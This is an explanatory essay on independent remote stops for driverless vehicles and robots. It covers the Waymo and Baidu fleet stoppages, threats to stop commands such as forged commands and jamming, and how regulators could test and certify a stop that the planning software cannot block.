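At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

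Cutting motor power to every car in the area would have made that evening worse if the cars had then needed a person on site to reset them. Waymo's crews and the emergency services had to retrieve a car by hand in at least 63 cases, and that number could have reached the hundreds. A company may need more people to clear the road after a stop that depends less on the driving software.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This should prevent many uncommanded stops, but it also removes a human check from some crossings. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. This is some evidence that they can cross them without a human check, although a person first confirmed an unknown share of those crossings.

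#### Wuhan

Baidu's robotaxis stopped across Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. that the cars were blocking roads, and they later blamed a suspected system failure and reported no injuries, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The number of cars affected is less certain. Reuters (2026) quoted a traffic officer who said it was at least 100. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, puts the number at 80 to 100 and says several cars behind them could not avoid a collision.

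The same article says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and carried out a minimal risk manoeuvre, in this case stopping where they were. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a broken link more likely than a fault in the driving software. One passenger heard an automated message in the car that mentioned a "network issue". A lost connection is a plausible explanation, but Baidu had not published the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

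If the explanation is right, Wuhan had the worst form of the problem with stopping on loss of signal. The 300 unwanted stops a day in the earlier example come from separate dropouts scattered over the city and the day, but a failure at the sender stops every car that depends on it at once. The company then needs to reach all its cars but has no connection to them.

Stopping in the lane made things worse. The passenger who heard the message was on an elevated section of a ring road, and his journey, normally 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. He could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. A driver approaching at 80 kilometres per hour who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 74 metres to stop. At night, the driver may also take longer to realise that the car ahead isn't moving. Zhu said the cars should ideally have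 pulled over.

Baidu suspended its service in Wuhan the next day. China also stopped authorising robotaxis for several months and had resumed by late July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). In August, passengers in some of Wuhan's outer districts could book Baidu's cars again.

A draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, addresses this kind of failure. According to 凤凰网科技, it requires the driving system to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance itself, rather than leave it to remote staff. That should make mass stoppages less likely. It also means that the driving software determines what happens after the link drops.

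#### The fireworks on 4 July

More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks on 4 July 2026. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Many people nearby reported losing mobile phone service. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless cars, told the station that a car without communications can't get help, and that there would not be enough remote assistants to free 100 stuck cars at once.

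*Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports that some of the cars ran out of battery and tow trucks had to remove them, but the company did not say how many. This easily overlooked problem can make a stop last longer than anyone intended, because a car waiting in traffic for hours still uses power to run its computers, and no command can move it once the battery is empty.

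Waymo's cars did not cause all the congestion. The president of the city's board of supervisors called the stalled cars one part of a "stew of bad things". Uber told the city that two-thirds of its own drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles per hour or less at 9 p.m. Uber blamed Waymo for blocking key roads, but the two companies compete, so Uber's account calls for some caution.

The mayor complained in a letter to the state that reports indicated "public safety manual overrides did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). These overrides should let emergency staff take control of a car and move it out of the way, as they did with two cars during the power cut. Designers tend to focus on making a stop hard to cancel, because an unexpected restart is dangerous. But if a car has stopped in front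 of a fire engine, someone on the street needs to be able to move it without the company's help.

When many cars stop at once, they can also block each other. This happened to some robotaxis in the December power cut, according to an essay from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote assistance system treats every car separately. Releasing a stopped fleet therefore requires a plan for the order in which the cars move.

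The stoppages have continued on a smaller scale. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) reports that several Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco in November 2026 when floodwater reached three feet in places.

#### Harm to a single person

A stop can also endanger the people inside a car. In May 2026, two vandals attacked a stationary Waymo in San Francisco late at night and shattered its windscreen while a passenger sat in the front seat. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that for about ten minutes he could not get customer service to move the car. Staying still was unsafe for him, but the car in the Cruise collision should have stayed still. An operator therefore needs to know what is around a car before telling it to stop or drive away.

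### The wrong person sends it

Anyone who can send a command that the machine accepts as genuine can use its remote stop. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested electric buses inside a disused mine to block outside signals. The manufacturer of one Chinese-made model had remote access for software updates and diagnostics, including access to the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable, but did not report that anyone had done so.

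Ruter had found an unintended remote stop. Any machine has one if its maker can change the software that controls its power. A fleet operator may carefully restrict who can press the stop button but overlook the update server. An attacker who reached that server could stop the machine or load software that ignores stop commands. A stop that relies on a relay with no updatable software is safe from the second attack, but the attacker could still make the planner halt the machine.

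Commercial robots have had similar weaknesses. In 2025 security researchers reported that several walking robots from one popular manufacturer used the same built-in key to protect their Bluetooth setup. Anyone within radio range who knew the key could take over a robot's main computer, and that robot could then attack others nearby. The attacker could start or stop the robot at will and discard any stop message that the main computer handles, but a separate receiver that cuts the motor power would still work.

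#### Checking who sent the command

Authentication means checking, usually with a secret key, that a command came from an authorised sender. The check takes milliseconds, during which the machine travels a few centimetres. The effect on reliability is larger, because a machine can reject a genuine stop command if the keys don't match, its clock is wrong or a digital certificate has expired. If the whole fleet's certificates expire on the same night, remote stops fail on every machine at once. A company can reduce this risk by letting machines accept a recently expired certificate for stop commands only, and by using the real keys in its daily tests.

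Launch ranges faced this problem decades ago. Their older receivers generally respond to combinations of audio tones, which an intruder with a strong enough transmitter could imitate. In April 2000 the ranges began looking for a more robust command link. The Range Commanders Council's *Enhanced Flight Termination System Study* (2002) compared seven designs, including one with encryption, and the US National Security Agency helped work out the security. The recommended approach includes a counter, a common defence against recording and resending a genuine command. The study also outlines a plan for managing the keys, which matters because a rocket loaded with the wrong key would not respond to a genuine destruct command.

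Jamming works even when stop messages are authenticated. A jammer can block the message to a car that needs one to stop, or halt every car in range that is designed to stop when it loses the signal. A second frequency band and a short wait before stopping both make these attacks harder, but the wait also lets a faulty planner run longer without supervision.

#### Limiting what one command can do

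A company can limit each operator to certain machines and actions. A stolen login that can halt 40 cars does less damage than one that can halt 2,000, and a stop command that cannot start, steer or unlock a car is less attractive to a thief. But an operator may then be unable to stop a colleague's vehicle, as with the all-stop in mines.

Limiting the rate of stops has a similar drawback. If the system allows 20 stops a minute, an attacker needs 100 minutes to halt the fleet of 2,000, which gives staff time to notice. But the company also needs 100 minutes to halt the fleet after discovering a dangerous fault.

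Two-person release requires a second person to approve a command before the system sends it. This protects against one dishonest or mistaken employee, but the stop has to wait for the slower of the two. If each person independently responds within 10 seconds 99% of the time, both do so only 98% of the time, which roughly doubles the chance of a late stop. A vehicle moving at 50 kilometres per hour travels another 139 metres for every 10 seconds of delay.

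That is unacceptable when one car is about to hit someone, so one person should be able to stop it alone. Requiring two people to approve makes more sense for halting a whole city's fleet or restarting machines after a stop. Restarting is rarely urgent unless a stopped car is blocking an emergency vehicle, and in that case the person beside the car can see more than a second approver in an office.

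Staggered stops halt a fleet in groups. A company could stop its 2,000 cars in 20 groups of 100, with 30 seconds between groups. If staff recognised a forged command after 45 seconds and cancelled it, only 200 cars would have stopped. The company could also choose the groups so that neighbouring cars don't block the same junction or each other.

The last group, however, keeps driving for nine and a half minutes, and the fleet as a whole drives about 158 hours more than if every car had stopped at once. If the fault behind the stop causes one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours of driving, about 0.016 failures are expected in that time. If a bad update is causing one every 10 hours, about 16 are expected, and the company should stop every car immediately. A reasonable rule would let one person order a staggered stop but require two to order an immediate stop of the whole fleet, with the second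 person on duty at all times.

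## How could an independent remote stop be certified?

An approving body can certify a remote stop without verifying the planning software, even if the planner is learned, provided the evidence for the stop holds whatever the planner does. The body needs a complete list of the ways the planner could affect the stop, such as a shared wire, a shared battery or a route out of radio range, and a reason why none of them would make the stop fail.

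EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510* (2023), a proposed guide for drones at risk level SAIL IV, accepts part of this reasoning. Developers normally have to follow a rigorous process for any software whose errors could directly cause a loss of control. The guide lets them relax this if a sufficiently independent part of the design contains the effects of the error. But they cannot use a termination system to justify treating a failure as less serious, since that system acts only after the operator has lost control. The guide doesn't cover AI, which may need separate evidence.

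Certifying the stop therefore doesn't certify the planner. Approving bodies assess the stop itself using four kinds of evidence: a demonstrated reliability figure, an analysis showing that no single failure can keep the stop from working, a safety rating for the stop function, and a safety case that sets out the overall argument.

### Counting successful stops

The most direct evidence is to press the button many times. If a stop works with probability R, the chance that it works in every one of n tests is R multiplied by itself n times. To claim R with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%, which gives:

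tests needed without a failure = ln 0.05 ÷ ln R

For the launch ranges' figure of 0.999, this comes to 2,995 tests, or about 4,740 if one test fails. A reliability of 0.99 takes 299 tests, and 0.9 takes 29.

No rocket programme can fire 2,995 sets of destruct charges, so the ranges rely on component tests and analysis. Accounting for redundancy in the analysis reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose a rocket carries two identical termination units, either of which can end the flight. If 99 tests of the unit all succeed, engineers can be 95% confident that each one works at least 97% of the time. At that reliability, if the units fail independently, both would fail on fewer than one in 1,000 flights.

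This reduction in testing is justified only if the two units fail independently. If one in ten of a unit's failures also disables the other, the pair could fail nearly four times in 1,000. The analysis replaces about 2,900 tests with an argument about shared causes of failure, and that argument needs as much scrutiny as the tests would have received.

According to the Code of Federal Regulations, Part 417, the former US launch rule, required engineers to account for wear from storage, transport and handling, and to identify functions, including backups, that were untested or untestable.

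Remote stops are easier to test on road vehicles, because stopping a car does not destroy it. At one test every five minutes, a single car could complete 2,995 stops in about ten days of continuous testing, and 20 cars could do it in half a day, so a carmaker has no good reason to rely on prediction alone.

However, the count is valid only for the conditions tested. Operators use a remote stop when something has gone wrong, so 2,995 stops with a working planning computer would provide little evidence that the stop works when they need it. Testers therefore need to run many of the tests with a faulty computer, and at a range of speeds and signal strengths.

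### Looking for a failure that defeats both

A fault tree starts with the event that engineers want to prevent and works backwards to its causes. For a delivery robot, the event might be "the robot drives into traffic and nobody can stop it". This happens only if the planner steers into the road and the stop fails, so engineers join these two causes with an AND gate. An OR gate goes below "the stop fails" because any one of several causes is enough, such as a dead receiver, welded relay contacts or a brake that doesn't engage.

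The engineers then look for the smallest combinations of causes that produce the event. Most of these will pair a planning fault with a stop fault. But if the planning computer also runs the robot's modem, one corrupted program could steer the robot into the road and discard the stop command. That program appears on both sides of the AND gate, so its failure alone can produce the event.

Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the planning fault when the planner is a learned model. When assessing the stop for approval, engineers can assume that the planner has already failed and set the fault's probability to one. The tree then gives the probability that the stop fails when someone needs it, which is the number the approving body wants.

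Failure modes and effects analysis, another common method, works in the opposite direction. Analysts take each component in turn, consider how it could fail and trace the consequences. Part 417 also required a search for "sneak circuits", unintended paths through which a command could act, or fail to act, even though every component was working properly.

All of these methods can miss a shared cause of failure if nobody drew it on the diagram. Dependent-failure analysis looks for such causes directly. Under EASA's 2023 proposal, engineers must at least check whether a part and whatever contains its failure share hardware, software, a power source, or inputs such as satellite navigation. They must also consider errors in manufacturing, installation and maintenance, and local hazards such as ice.

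Under the proposal, any set of failures counts as a single failure unless engineers can show that the failures are independent. That rule would have required the Airspeeder's developer to explain why a hard landing could not damage both the flight controls and the kill switch, which were in the same box.

EASA also counts a termination system that activates by mistake as a loss of control. The developer must therefore show that false activations are rare, even if the system always works when it is needed. This requirement can determine how rigorously the system's software has to be developed.

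### Rating the stop function

Machinery engineers usually rate a safety function by how often it may fail dangerously. ISO 13849 uses performance levels from a to e, and IEC standards use safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) from A to D and sets hardware failure targets for B to D.

| Average time between dangerous failures | Performance level | SIL | ASIL hardware target |
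|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 hours | a | None | None |
| 100,000 to 333,000 hours | b | 1 | None |
| 333,000 to 1 million hours | c | 1 | None |
| 1 million to 10 million hours | d | 2 | None |
| 10 million to 100 million hours | e | 3 | B and C |
| 100 million to 1 billion hours | None | 4 | D |

The rows are only roughly equivalent. Engineers choose an ASIL by judging how severe an accident would be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could avoid harm. With no driver, they usually have to assign the worst rating for the last factor. The ASIL figures also cover only random hardware faults. For software, all three schemes rely mainly on how carefully the developers worked, because programming errors don't occur at a steady rate.

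ISO 13850 sets performance level c as the minimum for an emergency stop. DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, calculates the levels for a robot cell and, separately, for used robots in a new installation. A level achieved in one installation doesn't automatically apply to another.

A failure rate per hour can't be compared directly with the launch ranges' 0.999, which is the chance of working on demand. The conversion depends on how often someone tests the stop. If a stop only just earns performance level d, the car drives 15 hours a day and staff test the stop once a year, the average chance that it is already broken when needed is about 1 in 365. That is nearly three times the 1 in 1,000 that the ranges allow. With monthly tests, the chance falls to about 1 in 4,400.

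The ratings give limited credit for separation. The 2015 edition of ISO 13849 scored two-channel designs out of 100 for their resistance to common-cause failures, with 65 points needed to pass. Separation earned 15 points and diversity 20, so a design with neither could still score exactly 65 by meeting every other criterion. The score applied to the two channels of the safety function and did not measure how well either was separated from a planner.

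A rating also covers only the stop function, not gaps in radio coverage or the operator's failure to notice a danger. If operators miss one danger in ten, the whole stop chain fails at least one time in ten, even if the receiver and relay have the highest rating. Buyers can easily mistake the rating on a stop controller's data sheet for a rating of the whole chain.

### Arguing the whole case

A safety case can cover what the other methods leave out. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, sets out what such a case should address without prescribing a design or a pass mark. Developers make claims, support each one with an argument and evidence, and respond to a long list of hazards and common mistakes. An independent assessor then reviews the case.

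For a remote stop, the main claim might be that nothing the planning software does can keep the car moving after an authorised person has ordered it to stop. That depends on showing that the command arrives in time, the receiver ignores the planner, the brakes hold, and a restart doesn't release them. Test records could support the claim about the brakes, and a fault tree could support the one about the receiver. Any claim about the operator needs evidence from drills with real staff; a rating or a count of button presses would not be enough.

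UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during operation that would show if a claim is false. If the company claims that 99.9% of commands arrive within a second, it should measure delivery times and reopen the safety case when they get worse.

The 2026 UN rules on automated driving take a similar approach and subject the safety case to review by an authority or its assessor, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. An amendment submitted that June, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have the safety case describe how each feature responds to failures, including through redundancy, diverse systems or removing the automated function. An independent stop would fit that description well, but so would a backup computer running the planner's own software. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous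 Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements.

The value of a safety case depends on who reviews it. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". In the same consultation, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation said the text does not specify whether reviewers must come from outside the company, what qualifications they need, or who is responsible if an approved system later proves unsafe. It wants companies to be able to use their own staff as reviewers if they are organisationally separate from the developers. It also argued that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the rules call for.

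That last objection is much weaker for a remote stop than for a driving system. Judging whether a car handles every foreseeable junction takes expertise in simulation and a very large number of scenarios, but a reviewer can check a well-separated stop with its wiring diagram, its source code and a test track. The UN rules allow authorities to run confirmatory tests, and checking a remote stop would be a good use of one.

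The UN working party plans to submit detailed guidance on the rules for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### Four industries compared

| | Who approves | What the stop must be independent of | Figure | Is the link covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets (US) | FAA, or the range's safety office | Guidance, and any cause that could disable both halves of the stop | 0.999 at 95% confidence for the most dangerous flights | Yes, with a required signal margin |
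| Drones (EU, flights needing an independent stop) | National authority, often on the operator's declaration | Automatic flight control and guidance | Under 1 failure in 100 per flight hour, assumed after EASA's tests | Yes, including tests in flight |
| Machinery | Usually the manufacturer, by declaration | No separate path required, but the stop must override all other functions | Performance level c or better for an emergency stop | Message errors and lost signals, but not coverage |
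| Road vehicles | Type approval authority, or the manufacturer itself in the US | Nothing specific | None for a remote stop | Only through the safety case and cybersecurity rules |

Road vehicles have good technical standards for brakes and electronics, but no rule requires the remote stop command to meet them. A carmaker could have an ASIL D braking system and still route the remote stop through an unrated planner.

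### What approval on one day misses

An approving body examines a particular version of a machine, but a driverless car may receive new software every few weeks. The company may also update the operator's console, the servers and the modem.

UN Regulation 156 requires vehicle manufacturers to have an audited system for managing software updates. Before each release, the manufacturer must determine whether the update affects anything the authority approved, and keep a record. If it does, the manufacturer may need to have the approval extended first. Identification numbers link the software on a car to the approvals that depend on it.

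A remote stop benefits from this only if the approval describes it in enough detail. Suppose an update puts the modem into a power-saving mode that delays incoming messages by four seconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car would then travel another 56 metres before braking, but a careless review might miss this because the stop's own program hasn't changed. The approval should therefore set a maximum delay and list every component in the stop chain, including the company's servers, even though they are not part of the vehicle. Any update that changes a listed component should trigger a new test.

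UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, requires the manufacturer to assess threats to the vehicle, including attacks through its servers and communication channels, and to test its defences. The manufacturer must also keep monitoring for attacks after the cars are sold and report to the authority at least once a year. This should protect the stop command against forgery, but neither regulation requires a car to have a remote stop. Both apply to new cars in the EU and several other markets, but not in the US.

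Consumer Reports wants safety claims to remain valid through frequent software updates, while the Alliance fears that extensive documentation will freeze designs and slow improvements. An independent stop eases this conflict, as separate termination software does on rockets, because retraining the planner doesn't change the stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN drafters have listed system updates and deactivation of the driving system as subjects for later versions.

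#### Testing a stop that nobody uses

Most cars will go for months without a real remote stop, so regular tests are needed to find any failure in the stop system. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A*, older guidance for airliners, treats "checkability", the ability to check a component's condition, as a design feature.

A quick daily test rarely covers everything. Staff might send the command to a parked car and confirm that the relay opens, without finding out whether the brakes would stop the car at speed. The chance that the stop is broken when needed is then:

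chance of being broken ≈ failure rate × (share covered × time between quick tests + share missed × time between full tests) ÷ 2

Suppose the stop breaks once in 100,000 hours and a quick test after each 15-hour day finds 90% of failures. Those failures leave the stop broken less than 0.01% of the time. But if nobody ever runs a full test, the other 10% accumulate and leave it broken about 2.7% of the time on average over a ten-year life. A full test from driving speed every month brings the total down to about 0.03%. Approval should therefore specify both what the test must exercise and how often staff must run it. Real stops can count as full tests if the car records them properly.

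#### When the network changes

A mobile network can change without any action by the car's maker or the body that approves the car. When AT&T closed its 3G network in the United States in February 2022, some older cars lost their automatic crash alerts. A company may also switch to a cheaper network provider with poorer coverage, or a provider may change how it prioritises messages during congestion.

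It makes more sense to approve a performance requirement, such as the longest acceptable delay, than a particular network, because approval of a network would quickly become useless. The company would then have to measure its performance against the requirement. A car that relies on a regular "keep going" signal takes these measurements automatically. At one signal a second, it makes 54,000 measurements in a 15-hour day, so a bad change of provider would show up within hours. The stop command must use the same route as the signal for the measurements to apply to it.

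### A one-sentence requirement

The drone rule asks for a stop that is reliable, predictable and independent of flight control. For a driverless car, the shortest equivalent might be:

> An authorised person outside the vehicle must be able to stop it within a declared time and keep it stopped, by a means that no failure or action of its planning software can block, delay or undo.

The phrase "failure or action" covers a working planner that drives the vehicle into a tunnel, and "keep it stopped" covers restarts. The declared time allows a two-stage stop, as long as the planner cannot extend that time.

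The sentence doesn't prescribe a radio or a relay, so it fits the UN drafters' mandate to stay technology neutral. An authority could test compliance by sending the stop command while the planning computer was frozen, restarting, demanding full speed or flooding the car's internal network with messages. It would also cut the link, and in each case measure how long the car took to stop and how far it travelled. With 299 successful stops, it could add a reliability figure of 0.99, and with 2,995 it could add the ranges' figure of 0.999.

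#### The case against it

Cost is the easiest objection to answer for a large fleet. Suppose the extra receiver and controller cost $500 per car and a second mobile connection costs $10 a month. Over five years of 15-hour days, they would add about 4 cents per hour of driving. If engineering and approval cost $10 million, a company with 2,000 cars would pay $5,000 per car, while one with 100,000 cars would pay $100. The requirement would therefore favour large companies, unless suppliers sold approved stops that small companies could install.

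False stops are a more serious problem. If the new equipment wrongly stopped each car once in 100,000 hours, a fleet of 2,000 cars would have about 110 unwanted stops a year, plus any caused by lost signals. If one in a hundred led to a crash, the equipment would cause about one crash a year and would have to prevent more than that to be worthwhile. Any rule should limit false activations as well as failures to stop, as launch ranges do and EASA has proposed.

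An independent stop also gives attackers another target. Keeping its software fixed protects it from malicious updates but also prevents the company from repairing security flaws remotely. If researchers broke the stop's encryption, staff might have to visit every car. A compromise is to allow updates only through a physical connection at the depot, which robotaxis visit regularly but privately owned cars don't.

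The strongest objection is that existing fallbacks may be sufficient. Driverless cars can already plan their own stop, and some have a second computer to carry it out. Regulators have largely accepted this approach. China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, will apply to new types of vehicle from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it requires the driving system to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre when a person in the driver's seat fails to take over. A remote operator would also have been too slow to prevent the Cruise dragging, and many other collisions happen just as quickly.

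These fallbacks work when the car detects its own fault. They are less useful when the planner makes wrong decisions with high confidence for a minute or more, or when a bad update makes a whole fleet dangerous. Nobody has published enough data to show how often these failures happen. Consumer Reports wants companies' incident reports to record how far the fleet drove, whether the car began a minimal risk manoeuvre, and whether staff used remote assistance or remote operation. If the reports also recorded every stop command that came too late or had no effect, regulators could estimate how many crashes an independent stop would prevent.

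Regulators can apply the requirement to delivery robots and automated parking before they have those figures, because a false stop there does little harm. They should wait to apply it on motorways until manufacturers can show that the car will at least stay in its lane and warn the traffic behind it as it brakes.
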